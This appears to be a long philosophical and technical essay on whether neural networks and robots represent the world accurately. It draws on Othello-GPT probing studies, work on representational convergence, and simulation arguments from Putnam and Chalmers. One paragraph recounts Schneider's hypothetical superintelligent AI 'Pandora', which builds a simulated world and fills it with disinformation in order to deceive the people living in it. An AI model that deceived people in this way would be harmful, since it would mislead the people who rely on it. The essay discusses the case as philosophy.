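| Case | Task | Range of goals | Standard of accuracy | Does success guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | Bring about states in a given order | Many, with many steps | Close estimates of transition probabilities | Yes, within the error bound |
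| Short-term agent | Bring about the next state | Every one-step goal | The same | No |
| Agent to which every state looks the same | Bring about observations | Many, with many steps | The same | No |
| Taxi-route networks | Reach an address by legal turns | Routes like those in training | A map that matches the city | No |
| Orbit networks | Predict the next position | One | Use of masses, positions and velocities in new tasks | No |
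| Animal at the pools | Choose a pool | One | Sensations that follow depth | No |

The theorem and the orbit experiment are compatible. Vafa's network takes no actions and has a single task, so it isn't a general agent. Richens and colleagues require good estimates of what comes next, and the network does very well by a standard close to this. Vafa and colleagues also require that the quantities in Newton's laws guide how the network learns something new.

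Part of the trouble is that researchers use "world model" for many things. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, includes learned simulators and video generators, and notes that a model need only capture what matters for its purpose. That is reasonable, but once researchers have said which property of the world they mean, whether the machine has it right is still a factual question. Researchers make a mistake when they test one property and report a result about another.

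Richens and colleagues observe that an agent could be optimal for every goal in one environment without its policy showing which of two simultaneous conditions causes the other. Suppose wet paving and open umbrellas always go together on the robot's route. The robot could plan perfectly well whether it treated the wet paving as the cause of the umbrellas or as their effect. The difference would matter if a street-cleaning lorry soaked the paving under a clear sky. Richens and Everitt argued earlier that an agent that can adapt to enough changes of this kind must also have learned the causes.

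An engineer who wants to infer accuracy from success should therefore give the robot many different goals with many steps, and close some streets along the way. The results will still depend on which states the engineer has chosen to distinguish. Each goal in the theorem concerns states that a researcher has already listed and identified, so Newman's objection to purely structural knowledge doesn't apply. If the list contains "solid object ahead" but not "child ahead", a robot can succeed at every goal without distinguishing a child from a cardboard cut-out.

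## When researchers and machines sort the world differently

An engineer who tests a robot against a list of states assumes that the list divides up the street in roughly the same way as the robot's network does. If it doesn't, the engineer may conclude that the network has no picture of the street, when it has one that uses different categories. Something like this happened with Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained on the board game Othello in 2022. The network deals only with a board of 64 squares, and a short program can always work out what is on each square, so the researchers could check every claim about what the network had right.

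### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or F4, with no mention of discs, colours or a board. After training, 0.01% of the network's top predictions for the next move were illegal, compared with 93% before. Li's team also trained a copy without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network hadn't simply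 memorised games.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they trained probes on its internal activity. For each moment of a game, a probe received the network's internal numbers and learned to predict whether a given square was black, white or empty. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each of the network's 512 numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score(black) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂x₅₁₂

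The probe also scores "white" and "empty", using different weights for each, and picks the answer with the highest score. A linear probe can do very little computation of its own. A more complicated probe might work out the board for itself from traces of the moves, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

The linear probes were wrong about more than 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for probes of an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer of calculation were wrong about as few as 1.7% of squares on the trained network, but about 25% on an untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

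### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probes but changed the labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% with the black and white labels.

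Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, got almost the same figures and explained why the new labels suit the network. A person normally plays one colour for a whole game, but Othello-GPT predicts moves for each side in turn. Whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it and which to the opponent. ("Mine" is just a convenient name here, and doesn't imply that the network has a side.)

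| Disc on the square | Player to move | First label | Label that suits the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | black | mine |
| Black | White | black | yours |
| White | Black | white | yours |
| White | White | white | mine |

The table also shows why the first probes failed. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour of a disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

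c = m × t

A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them. Suppose it outputs "black" whenever am + bt + k is above zero. To classify both kinds of black disc correctly, a + b + k and −a − b + k must both be positive, so k must be positive. To classify both kinds of white disc correctly, a − b + k and −a + b + k must both be negative, so k must be negative. Since k can't be both, no choice of weights classifies all four kinds of disc correctly.

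Even the score of 75% makes sense, because a probe that recognised the empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73% of the time. The board starts with four discs and gains one with every move, so on average about 47% of its squares are empty.

### Editing the board inside the network

A probe can find information that a network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal numbers partway through its calculation until their probe's output showed a slightly different board, for example with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. If the network relied on this internal board, its predictions should change to moves legal on the edited board.

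Across 1,000 cases, the edited network's predictions differed from the legal moves on the edited board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could reach, so the network can't have been relying on similar positions from its training.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector at each layer:

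x′ = x + αw

Here x is the network's internal state, w is the probe's direction for "mine" on a particular square, and α sets the size of the push. The average error fell from 2.72 moves to 0.10. Pushing towards "empty" could also erase a disc.

The internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. Hazineh and colleagues found that editing the board in the last two layers had no effect, although probes could read it there almost perfectly. A version with only one layer played legal moves about 95% of the time without using the board information that a probe could find in it. Nanda's team found that, late in a game, the full network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it probably has more than one way of finding them.

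Later work has mostly confirmed the 2023 result and refined it. A probe's score is hard to interpret alone, because simple features of the input may already predict much of the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring it against a floor, which is what simple inputs can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

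Garg re-examined four well-known probing results this way, including the one on Othello. Some of the claims held up, but the input text itself largely explained others.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked at the network's individual units. In one layer, short rules described 913 of the 2,048 units well. A typical rule is that one square is empty, the next along a diagonal is "yours" and the one after that is "mine", which makes the empty square a legal move. Switching off the units for one such pattern affected moves that depended on it much more than moves that were legal for another reason. It rarely eliminated the dependent moves altogether, which again suggests that the network has other methods.

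Even "mine on C4" may not be a basic category for the network. The linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each combination of a square and its contents. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced these with one vector for each square, one for each kind of content, and a rule for combining the two. This probe was also 99% accurate, with slightly more than half as many parameters, and the researchers could recover the original directions from it. The labels that worked in 2023 therefore seem to be combinations of separate representations of squares and contents.

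### A different vocabulary or a mistake

Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that, in general, a model's variables need not be the ones we expect. Nanda and colleagues warn about "projecting our preconceptions" and give an example from physics. A network that calculates gravity might have a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a distorted representation of distance or a straightforward representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. They suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on who is looking.

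Errors need not depend on the observer, even if categories do. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can use c = m × t to translate "mine" and "yours" into "black" and "white", or the reverse, without losing anything. Translating a description of the board therefore doesn't change whether it is correct. When Li's team flipped E6 inside the network, the network's internal board no longer matched the game, and no choice of labels would have made it match.

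Whether an internal board is wrong depends on which game it is supposed to fit. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies networks trained on several versions of Othello, in which the same list of moves leads to different boards. If a network applied the standard rules to a game played under different ones, its board could be perfect for standard Othello but wrong for the game in progress, just as the robot's map of Mill Lane is wrong when used on Station Road.

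A mismatch can also come from a mistake in the translation. If a researcher is wrong about whose turn it is, every disc comes out the wrong colour, although nothing in the network has gone wrong. The same can happen with a robot's position. The delivery robot's map might record a lamp post as three metres ahead of the robot, while the council's map records where the post stands on the street. To compare the two maps, engineers need to know the robot's own position and heading. If they have the position wrong by ten metres, every lamp post will seem to be in the wrong place, even if the robot's map is accurate.

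Sometimes the machine's categories can't be translated into the researchers' categories. R switches on for both the child and the cut-out, so nobody can tell from R alone which one is there. If R means that something solid is ahead, the robot is failing to represent the difference between them, not representing something falsely.

Sutter and colleagues' proof about unrestricted translations gives us serious reason to worry that a sufficiently clever translation would make any network look right. But the Othello translation needs only one extra fact, whose turn it is, and applies the same rule to every square in every game. Researchers also used it to predict correctly what would happen when they edited the network.

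### Whether networks converge on one description

Such mismatches would matter less if all capable systems came to sort the world in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) predict something close to this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They compare training data to the shadows that prisoners see on the wall of Plato's cave. In their view, pictures and text are different shadows of the same reality, and networks should converge on a shared statistical model of that reality as they grow and learn more tasks.

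Huh and colleagues compared networks by which items they treat as similar. Using captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they listed the ten pictures closest to a given picture inside a vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption inside a language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both lists. Better language models tended to share more neighbours with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled one another more. They suggest that fewer internal arrangements work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ.

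*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that a network's size can inflate some of these similarity scores. A wider network describes each item with more numbers, which raises many scores even between unrelated networks. A deeper network has more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, so comparing two 30-layer networks gives 900 chances of a good match.

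To correct for both effects, Gröger's team shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They then took τ, a score that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, as the new zero:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Here s is the original score and 1 is a perfect match. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed at about 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbours. The networks matched in which items were close together, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation.

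However, convergence may not be limited to close neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that the measure that survived depends only on which items are related, while the overall measures also depend on numerical distances or similarities. They devised an overall measure that doesn't compare distances. For each network, it joins all the items with the shortest possible set of links, then counts how many links the two networks share. This measure still rose with ability after the correction, but the trend flattened when they also required the lengths of the shared links to match closely. Together, the two studies suggest that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place together, but much less so in how far apart they place them.

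### A shared reality or a shared way of life

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) propose instead that systems develop similar representations when they have similar senses, goals and surroundings. An animal's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and that matters to it. A bee's includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red. Most of the networks in these studies learned from photographs, text and category labels that people produced, so they may agree because they share a human Umwelt.

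If networks are converging on one best description, the remaining differences between them should mostly be noise, whereas the Umwelt hypothesis predicts systematic differences that suit each system's situation. Bosch and colleagues note that standard vision networks tend to recognise objects by texture, while people rely more on overall shape. This difference doesn't look like noise, but the evidence isn't decisive because current networks could be far from the endpoint that Huh and colleagues have in mind. Studying networks trained on echolocation or smells would be a better test.

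Bosch and colleagues also distinguish two standards for a world model. A realist judges a model by whether it matches a structure the world has independently of any observer. A pragmatist judges it by whether it captures the differences that matter for the system's goals. A hunting tiger, for example, needs to know where its prey is, but not where every particle is. By the pragmatist standard, a bat's representations are no more or less correct overall than a bee's.

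The pragmatist standard seems right for choosing categories. "Mine" and "yours" are more useful than "black" and "white" for predicting legal moves, but less useful for announcing the winner. A system can still apply its categories wrongly, however. A bat that locates a moth a metre to the left of its actual position has made a mistake, even though only bats sort the world in quite that way.

### Agreement and accuracy

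Agreement among networks is good evidence that their data have structure in common, but weaker evidence that the networks are right, because they may share their mistakes. Suppose two networks each answer yes-or-no questions wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong in only about 1 case in 82. If they learned the same errors from the same data, they always agree and are still wrong 10% of the time, so the second network adds no evidence that the first is right.

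Pictures and captions are far from independent. Someone who sees a photograph of the toy-shop cut-out may well caption it "a child outside a toy shop". A vision model would place the photograph near pictures of children, and a language model would place the caption near descriptions of children. The two placements would match even though the photograph shows a piece of cardboard, not a child.

The cut-out is also a problem for the theory behind the Platonic hypothesis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes each sensor maps events one-to-one onto observations, so no two events look the same. The child and the cut-out break this assumption if they produce the same image. Huh and colleagues admit a related limit, which is that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*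 accepts that networks become aligned but regards the Platonic interpretation as unmotivated.

Models can closely resemble one another and still be inaccurate, as an experiment with the game Othello shows. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game. When trained on all the random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. But Yuan and Søgaard compared the internal states of versions trained on only 20,000 games. After they had fitted a mapping between pairs of these models, the similarity scores for random games ranged from 74% to 93%, which they take as strong evidence that the models had learned the board. Yet these same versions made illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time. The scores also had no correction for chance of the kind that Gröger's team introduced a year later.

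According to Landau and Keren, researchers who want to say what a network represents would have to identify the internal states that carry the content, explain how those states contribute to success and failure at a task, and show what the states cause inside the network. The work on Othello-GPT did most of this with probes, edits and the rules of the game. Unlike comparisons between networks, it also had a program that gives the true board without using any network.

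For the delivery robot, the nearest equivalent would be a surveyor's measurements of the pavement, made without the robot's camera. A second network trained on sonar would also help, because grease on a lens doesn't affect sonar. Bosch and colleagues allow that very different senses may share some representations, such as that of a solid, impassable object, which vision, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all detect. If the camera network, the sonar network and the surveyor all placed a solid object outside the toy shop, the engineers would have good reason to believe that one was there, but they would need another test to find out whether it was a child.

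## Machines in simulated worlds and the dispute over what is real

Companies often train a robot's software in a simulator before they use the robot in the real world. A simulator is a program that keeps a list of objects, works out how they move, and calculates what a camera among them would record. Researchers can look up where everything in the simulator is instead of measuring it.

Suppose the delivery robot's program only ever runs in a simulator. The program issues motor commands, the simulator moves a simulated robot along a simulated pavement, and the program receives the brightness values that a camera on that robot would produce. A state that the engineers call ROCK switches on, and the simulated robot steers left. A researcher says that there is no rock, only array entries giving type 2, position (12.0, 5.0) and radius 0.4. Is the program wrong?

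### The traditional answer

In a 1980 paper in Haugeland's collection *Mind Design*, Jerry Fodor gave the traditional answer about a real program. Terry Winograd had written a program that arranged blocks on request, planned its moves, reported what was in front of it and discussed all this more or less in English. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had set up the computer's memory to hold the data it would have held if they had. Fodor concluded that "all its beliefs are false", and that the machine was merely a computer dreaming that it was a robot.

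Fodor also explained that this made no difference to how the program ran, because a program responds only to the form of the symbols it receives. It would do the same thing whether a sensor had produced them or a demon had typed them in to deceive it.

The human counterpart is the brain in a vat. A scientist keeps a brain alive in a laboratory and connects it to a computer, which supplies the signals that a body would have sent. The brain seems to be badly deceived, since it believes that it is walking in the sun when it is in a dark room. Sceptics use this case to cast doubt on everyday knowledge. Hanley (2016), in *Skepticism revisited*, sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

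1. If I know that I have hands, and know that anything with hands is not a brain in a vat, then I know that I am not a brain in a vat.
2. I don't know that I am not a brain in a vat, because such a brain could have exactly my experiences.
3. I do know that anything with hands is not a brain in a vat.
4. Therefore I don't know that I have hands.

The traditional answer assumes that ROCK is about rocks like those outside the laboratory, but no such rock has ever affected the program, so it is hard to see what would make ROCK about them. Fodor's verdict has the same problem. He thought the right causal links could give a machine's states their content, but Winograd's program had no causal links to blocks. If its states were about blocks, that was probably because Winograd used the English word "block" for them.

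### What "brain" and "vat" refer to

Putnam questioned this assumption in 1981. In his version, the universe contains nothing but brains in a vat and the automatic machinery that looks after them, so there are no scientists outside whose words the brains could have picked up. His argument runs as follows:

1. A word refers to things of a certain kind only if people's use of it has the right causal connection to things of that kind.
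2. The brains' use of "vat" has no such connection to vats. All their thoughts depend on the vat that keeps them alive, but this is as true of their thoughts about trees as of their thoughts about vats. What prompts them to use the word is the part of the computer's program that produces the appearance of a vat. The same goes for "brain".
3. So when these brains use the words "brain" and "vat", they don't refer to brains and vats. At most, they refer to simulated ones, or to the parts of the program responsible for them.
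4. If one of them thinks "I am a brain in a vat", the thought means at most that it is a simulated brain in a simulated vat. That is false, because in the simulation it is a person with arms and legs.
5. If someone who is not in a vat thinks "I am a brain in a vat", that is false too.
6. Therefore the thought is false whoever has it.

The argument doesn't apply to someone whom scientists put in a vat last night, because that person's words have a normal history. A common complaint is that the argument saves our knowledge of the world by making the meanings of our own words unknowable. I may be sure that my sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false, but if its meaning depends on where I have spent my life, I might not know what it means. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, argues that the causal theory doesn't have this consequence. The Internet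 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* concludes that it is still far from clear what Putnam proved.

For the program, steps 1 to 3 are enough. If they are right, ROCK isn't about stones, so the lack of stones in the computer doesn't make it false. (A language model attached to the same simulated camera could be a different case, since it may have inherited the word "rock" from people who live among rocks.) But this doesn't make ROCK true. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, points out that causal connections are not enough for reference. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and although their use of the word had causes, it referred to nothing. ROCK could be like "phlogiston", unless there is some reason to think that array entries are suitable things for it to refer to.

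### A hypothesis about what things consist of

Chalmers tries to supply such a reason without starting from a theory of reference. He begins with three hypotheses about our own world:

- **Creation:** beings outside physical space and time created it.
- **Computation:** beneath the particles that physicists study, there is a computational process that gives rise to them.
- **Mind and body:** our minds are outside physical space and time, but exchange signals with our bodies.

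Many people believe the first, a few physicists have taken the second seriously, and Descartes believed something like the third. None of them implies that there are no tables. If the second is true, tables are made of particles that are themselves made of bits, which is surprising in the way quantum mechanics was.

Chalmers then combines the three and adds that the creators designed the computation to simulate a world. He argues that this is exactly the situation of someone who has always been connected to a computer simulation, like most of the people in the film *The Matrix*. So anyone who discovered they were in this situation should conclude that tables are made of bits, not that they had been wrong to believe in tables.

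An obvious objection, like Searle's about simulated rainstorms, is that a simulated table is not a table. Chalmers answers with two principles. The first is that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could be what underlies physics. The second is that if a computation does underlie physics, it makes no difference what hardware runs it or whether somebody built it as a simulation. He adds that the computation must be connected to people's experiences in the right way, so a simulation with nobody connected to it is still only a simulation.

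Chalmers agrees with Putnam that what a word refers to depends on the speaker's situation. Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, is bald and floats in a pod, but he believes that he has hair. On Chalmers's view this belief is true, because Neo's word "hair" refers to virtual hair, which consists of bits in the machines' computer. Our word doesn't refer to virtual hair unless we are in a simulation ourselves, in which case our hair consists of bits and is still real hair.

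By the same reasoning, ROCK is correct when a type 2 entry lies in the simulated robot's path. The researcher who says the computer contains no rock is also correct, because the researcher's word "rock" refers to stone.

The simulation Chalmers has in mind tracks every particle, but a robotics simulator is much cruder. It might cover half a dozen streets and store only each object's shape, weight and friction. Chalmers compares crude simulations like this to worlds in which tables exist but have no atoms, or in which nothing exists beyond the edge of town. An inhabitant who believed in atoms or distant cities would be wrong about them but right about the tables. The delivery program can make few errors of this kind, since nothing in it represents atoms.

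If the program opened the simulated robot's casing to investigate its own workings, it would find no processor, because the processor that runs it is in the researchers' building. Chalmers describes simulated creatures whose behaviour follows rules separate from the physics of their surroundings. He says that if these creatures became scientists, they would correctly conclude that their minds lie outside their physical world.

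### Whether a simulator contains space

The rock is supposed to be ahead of the robot, but the array has no front or back. Two entries may be far apart on a memory chip while the objects they describe are touching. Two of Chalmers's critics, Terry Horgan and Christopher Peacocke, focus on this problem. Chalmers reports their arguments and replies to them in *The Simulation Hypothesis*.

Horgan thinks that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties such as distance and shape. On his view, a brain in a vat is wrong because it attributes those same properties to the things around it, and nothing there has them. Chalmers grants that something in the brain's experience is false, but argues that our own experience is false in the same respect. We see an apple's red as a simple quality spread over its skin. Scientists have found no such quality, but it is still correct to call apples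 red. Similarly, we experience space as a fixed container. Physicists don't describe it that way, but it is still correct to say that the basketball player Michael Jordan is over six feet tall. Horgan holds that not just anything can take the place of space, and that a simulator's digital relations don't qualify, but Chalmers finds it unclear why they don't.

Horgan's objection relies on conscious experience. If the delivery program has none, it isn't acquainted with space in Horgan's sense, so it has no such acquaintance to misapply. One can still ask whether the simulator's coordinates amount to distances. For Chalmers, space is whatever plays a certain role: things move through it continuously, they interact more when they are closer together, and their distance from us causes our experiences of distance.

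Peacocke replies by imagining a world of sounds on a flat surface. Each sound affects only sounds close to it in pitch, and can drift up or down in pitch. Pitch then plays the first two parts of the role, but it still isn't a direction in space. Chalmers answers that if pitch had also always caused our experience of a third dimension, we would say we had discovered what that dimension consists of. He admits that the case is less clear without the link to experience.

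That admission matters for the program, which may have no experiences. Chalmers's argument is about people who have experiences, and extending his conclusion to a machine without them takes an extra assumption. One could assume that the program's distance readings do for it what experience does for us, which seems reasonable for a state that only guides steering.

### Words that don't change their reference

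Chalmers thinks that only some words change their reference inside a simulation. "Water" and "hair" do, because they refer to whatever the speaker has been dealing with. "Friend" and "action" keep the same reference, because anything that plays the right part counts as a friend or an action, whatever it consists of. He thinks this is harmless, since people in a simulation can really have friends and perform actions.

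Hanley argues that it isn't harmless, because "desert" and "city" look like words of the same sort. Suppose a brain in a vat in Tucson thinks "I am not in a desert city". It can't be thinking about Tucson, but it may well be thinking about deserts and cities in general. Since the brain is in a desert city, its thought seems false outside the simulation, though true within it. One could avoid this by making "city", "vat" and all such words depend on what things are made of. But Hanley argues that what I imagine when I imagine being a brain in a vat would then depend on whether I am already in a simulation, which I can't tell.

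In his original paper, Chalmers gives part of the answer by separating the location of a brain from the location of a person. If Descartes was right that the mind is immaterial, an angel might notice that no sunlight falls on someone's mind, but it would be wrong to conclude that the person isn't outdoors. Similarly, for the robot, "ahead" means ahead of the body that the program steers, not ahead of the computer in the researchers' building. If "solid object" means anything that blocks that body's way, a simulated rock is a solid object in the same sense as a real one.

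R, the state that makes the robot brake, has to be judged differently if its content is that a *child* is ahead. The simulator's child is a shape that follows a path, and it feels nothing. Grace Helton, another of Chalmers's critics, argues that his reasoning may show that tables in a simulation are real, but not that there are other minds in it. Chalmers largely agrees, because he doesn't think that consciousness is just a matter of structure. If being a child includes having a mind, then even on Chalmers's view "a child is ahead" is false in the simulator, while "a solid object is ahead" can be true.

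Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, raise a similar doubt about colours. On one controversial theory, greenness is a basic quality of grass itself, distinct from the light it reflects. Simulated grass might copy the pattern of reflected light but lack this quality. "Grass is green" would then have two readings, one true in the simulation and one false, which would make Chalmers "half-right and half-wrong". Summers and Arvan don't claim that the theory is true. The false reading seems to require a speaker who has experienced green, so it is unlikely to apply to a program that only sorts brightness values.

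### Moving the program to a real robot

After ten years, the company copies the program into a real robot and sends it down a real street. On the first morning there is a lump of granite on the pavement. ROCK switches on, and the robot steers round it.

On the traditional view, ROCK is now right for the first time. But if ROCK works like the word "water", it may only now have become wrong. Hanley describes a traveller whom magic carries from Earth to Twin Earth, where the rivers contain XYZ. When the traveller sees a river and thinks "That's water", the thought is false, because the traveller's word still refers to H₂O. Similarly, after ten years of use for array entries, ROCK may still refer to them, and applying it to granite would then be a mistake.

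Chalmers discusses the opposite move, in which someone who has lived a normal life was connected to a simulation yesterday and now seems to be in a Las Vegas casino. That person's idea of Las Vegas is anchored to the city outside the simulation, so the belief "I am in Las Vegas" is false, while earlier beliefs about the ocean or a birthplace stay true. If the program's states are anchored in the same way, its records of the simulated streets remain correct after the move, but its reports about the new street start out wrong. Chalmers doesn't say how long the anchor would take to shift. It might never shift if the engineers have frozen the program's settings.

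ROCK was useful in training because it came on when something would have blocked the way, so theories like Millikan's and Shea's would give it a content such as "something solid is ahead". That seems the best description of such a simple state, and it is true of both the array entry and the granite. What a rock is made of made no difference to the training, so ROCK shouldn't be treated like "water". Doing so leads to the strange conclusion that the robot is mistaken even as it steers round a real rock. A more sophisticated program might have learned that rocks never chip and all weigh 40 kilograms, so it could be wrong about more on a real street.

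The answer could change if the company's engineers used the simulator only to prepare the program for real streets. Shea allows design to give an artifact's states their function, so one could argue that ROCK was about real rocks from the beginning. In that case, it was a false alarm every time it came on in the simulator, and the traditional answer was right. But the training rewarded the program for avoiding array entries, and it isn't obvious whether the function given by design or the one given by training should take priority.

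### A simulator built to mislead

Schneider, in *Illusory world skepticism*, accepts that simulated objects are real but denies that this protects people in a simulation from illusion. She imagines a superintelligent AI called Pandora that builds a simulated world to deceive the people in it. Pandora gives this world laws unlike those of the world outside, a fake history and an invented religion, and fills its internet with AIs that spread disinformation. Schneider contrasts this with simulations that aim at precision, such as climate models. For her, an illusory world is one whose maker sets out to distort things on a large scale.

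In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) replies that a maker can try to deceive people and fail. People who work out Pandora's laws are right about their own world and merely ignorant of the one outside. They would be wrong only if they thought the same laws held there too. He agrees that a simulation could contain a lot of local misinformation, as the ordinary world does.

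Researchers who wanted to mislead the delivery program could do so in several ways, and the results differ:

| What the researchers do | What the program represents | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Set gravity to half its real strength | Dropped parcels fall slowly | Yes, until it moves to a real robot |
| Show a rock to the camera but let the robot drive through it | Something solid is ahead | No |
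| Delete everything more than 50 metres behind the robot | The rock is still at the last corner | No |
| Write journeys that never happened into its memory | It passed a rock yesterday | No |
| Feed it random camera values that happen to look like a street | Something solid is ahead | No, because nothing is there |

Nearly everything the program represents about its surroundings is false only in the last case. Chalmers says the same about a person whose experiences have no cause but look orderly by a huge coincidence. In the other cases, something steady produces the signals, and the program can be right about it.

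The rock that the robot can drive through might be a trick or a programming error. The program is wrong in either case, so the maker's intentions don't seem to matter as much as Schneider suggests. But she is right that beliefs about real objects can still be false.

In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues that anyone who suspects they are in a simulation should also suspect that their memories are fabricated, and can't rely on their usual assumptions about what simulators would do and why. He doesn't intend this to show that the idea of living in a simulation refutes itself. Chalmers disagrees with him about memory because he thinks it would be as reliable in most simulations as it is anywhere else. The program can't tell whether its memory is reliable by consulting that memory, but the researchers can check whether anyone has edited it.

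### Four kinds of disagreement

The researcher who says there is no rock, only entries in an array, could be disagreeing with the program in several ways, and different evidence is relevant to each.

Sometimes the array and the program describe *the same facts in different terms*. The array places the rock 12 metres east and 5 metres north of the corner of the map, while the program places it 3 metres ahead of the robot and slightly to the left. The robot's position and heading are enough to convert one description into the other, as with the lamp post on the council's map. The researchers should test the conversion on rocks they didn't use to work it out. If it keeps giving the right answer, the two descriptions agree about the street.

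The researcher and the engineers may instead be using the same word for different things. The researcher means stone by "rock", while the engineers' label ROCK stands for a state about type 2 entries or about anything solid. Researchers can try to find out which by studying the training logs, which record what switched ROCK on and what the scoring rewarded. They can also test the program with an invisible barrier or a flat picture of a rock. But two researchers might agree about all the results and still disagree about whether a state's content depends on its history, its present use or its designers' purposes. More experiments on the program wouldn't settle that disagreement, which is about the theory of content.

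The words "only entries in an array" suggest a disagreement about levels of description. Critics ask Chalmers exactly which bits make up a virtual chair. He answers that nobody can say exactly which part of the quantum wavefunction, the basic description of matter in physics, makes up an ordinary chair either, yet the chair exists. So the researcher is right that the simulated objects are entries in an array, but may be wrong that they are nothing more.

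It matters whether the entries do more than describe a rock. A list of rock positions that no program uses only describes rocks. In the simulator, changing 5.0 to 6.0 changes both the camera image and the place where the robot gets stuck, and researchers can test this by making the change. Godfrey-Smith draws a similar line, for minds, between representing a process and realising it, and he doubts that writing values to memory can realise one. Chalmers replies that parts of a computer do affect one another. A rock seems an easier case than a mind, since ROCK requires only something that blocks the way. Someone might accept all this and still refuse to call a pattern of bits an object. Chalmers thinks that, to be consistent, such a person should also deny that there are tables.

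Finally, the researchers' description and the program's may *contradict each other*. For example, ROCK may come on because of a simulated smear on the simulated lens when the array has no entry for anything within 20 metres. Translation or a change of level can't resolve this, because both descriptions concern whether something is in the way, and only one can be right. Researchers can look up the entries or drive the simulated robot through the spot. Usually the program will turn out to be wrong, but researchers should check that they looked up the right street.

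In all four cases, the researchers can compare the program's internal states with the array, read the simulator's code and the scoring rules, and change one entry and run the same minute again. The program has only its camera values, its memory and the results of its own movements. From these, it can discover that some rocks don't stop the robot. It could discover the simulator only if the simulator had a visible flaw, as in the film *The Thirteenth Floor*, where a driver who tries to leave California finds the road closed and faint green electronic mountains in the distance.

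Suppose the researchers tell the program that nine of every ten copies of it run in simulators, with inputs that look just like those on a real street. Peacocke holds that someone who sees a cube can know from this that they are not in a simulation. Chalmers compares such a person to a visitor who sees a real zebra in a zoo, but knows that in nine out of ten countries every zoo zebra is a hologram. The visitor should be 90% confident that this one is a hologram too. By the same reasoning, even the copy on the real street should be 90% confident that it is in a simulator. On the traditional view, it should then doubt that the rocks it detects are real, while on Chalmers's view it need only doubt what they consist of.

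The researchers have better access only to the program's world. Chalmers thinks they can't rule out being in a simulation themselves. If they are in one, somebody outside it could look at their lump of granite and see only entries in an array. The researchers would still be right about whether there is a type 2 entry in the simulated robot's path.

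## What a machine's own account can settle

Researchers can often see that a robot is wrong about its surroundings even when the robot cannot detect the error. R, the state that makes the delivery robot brake, works the same way whether it is right or wrong. Some philosophers think that R therefore represents nothing. On their view, a mistake that only an onlooker can see exists only in the onlooker's description of the machine.

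### Errors that a system can find for itself

Mark Bickhard's *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content* argues for this view by looking at codes. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S, but only for someone who already knows the letter. Bickhard thinks every code depends in this way on content that already exists, so content can't begin with codes. Training a network until its states match things in the street doesn't help. Such matches are common in nature, and a system can't use one unless it knows what its state matches. A system with only codes could also check them only against other codes, which Bickhard takes to be the old problem of scepticism.

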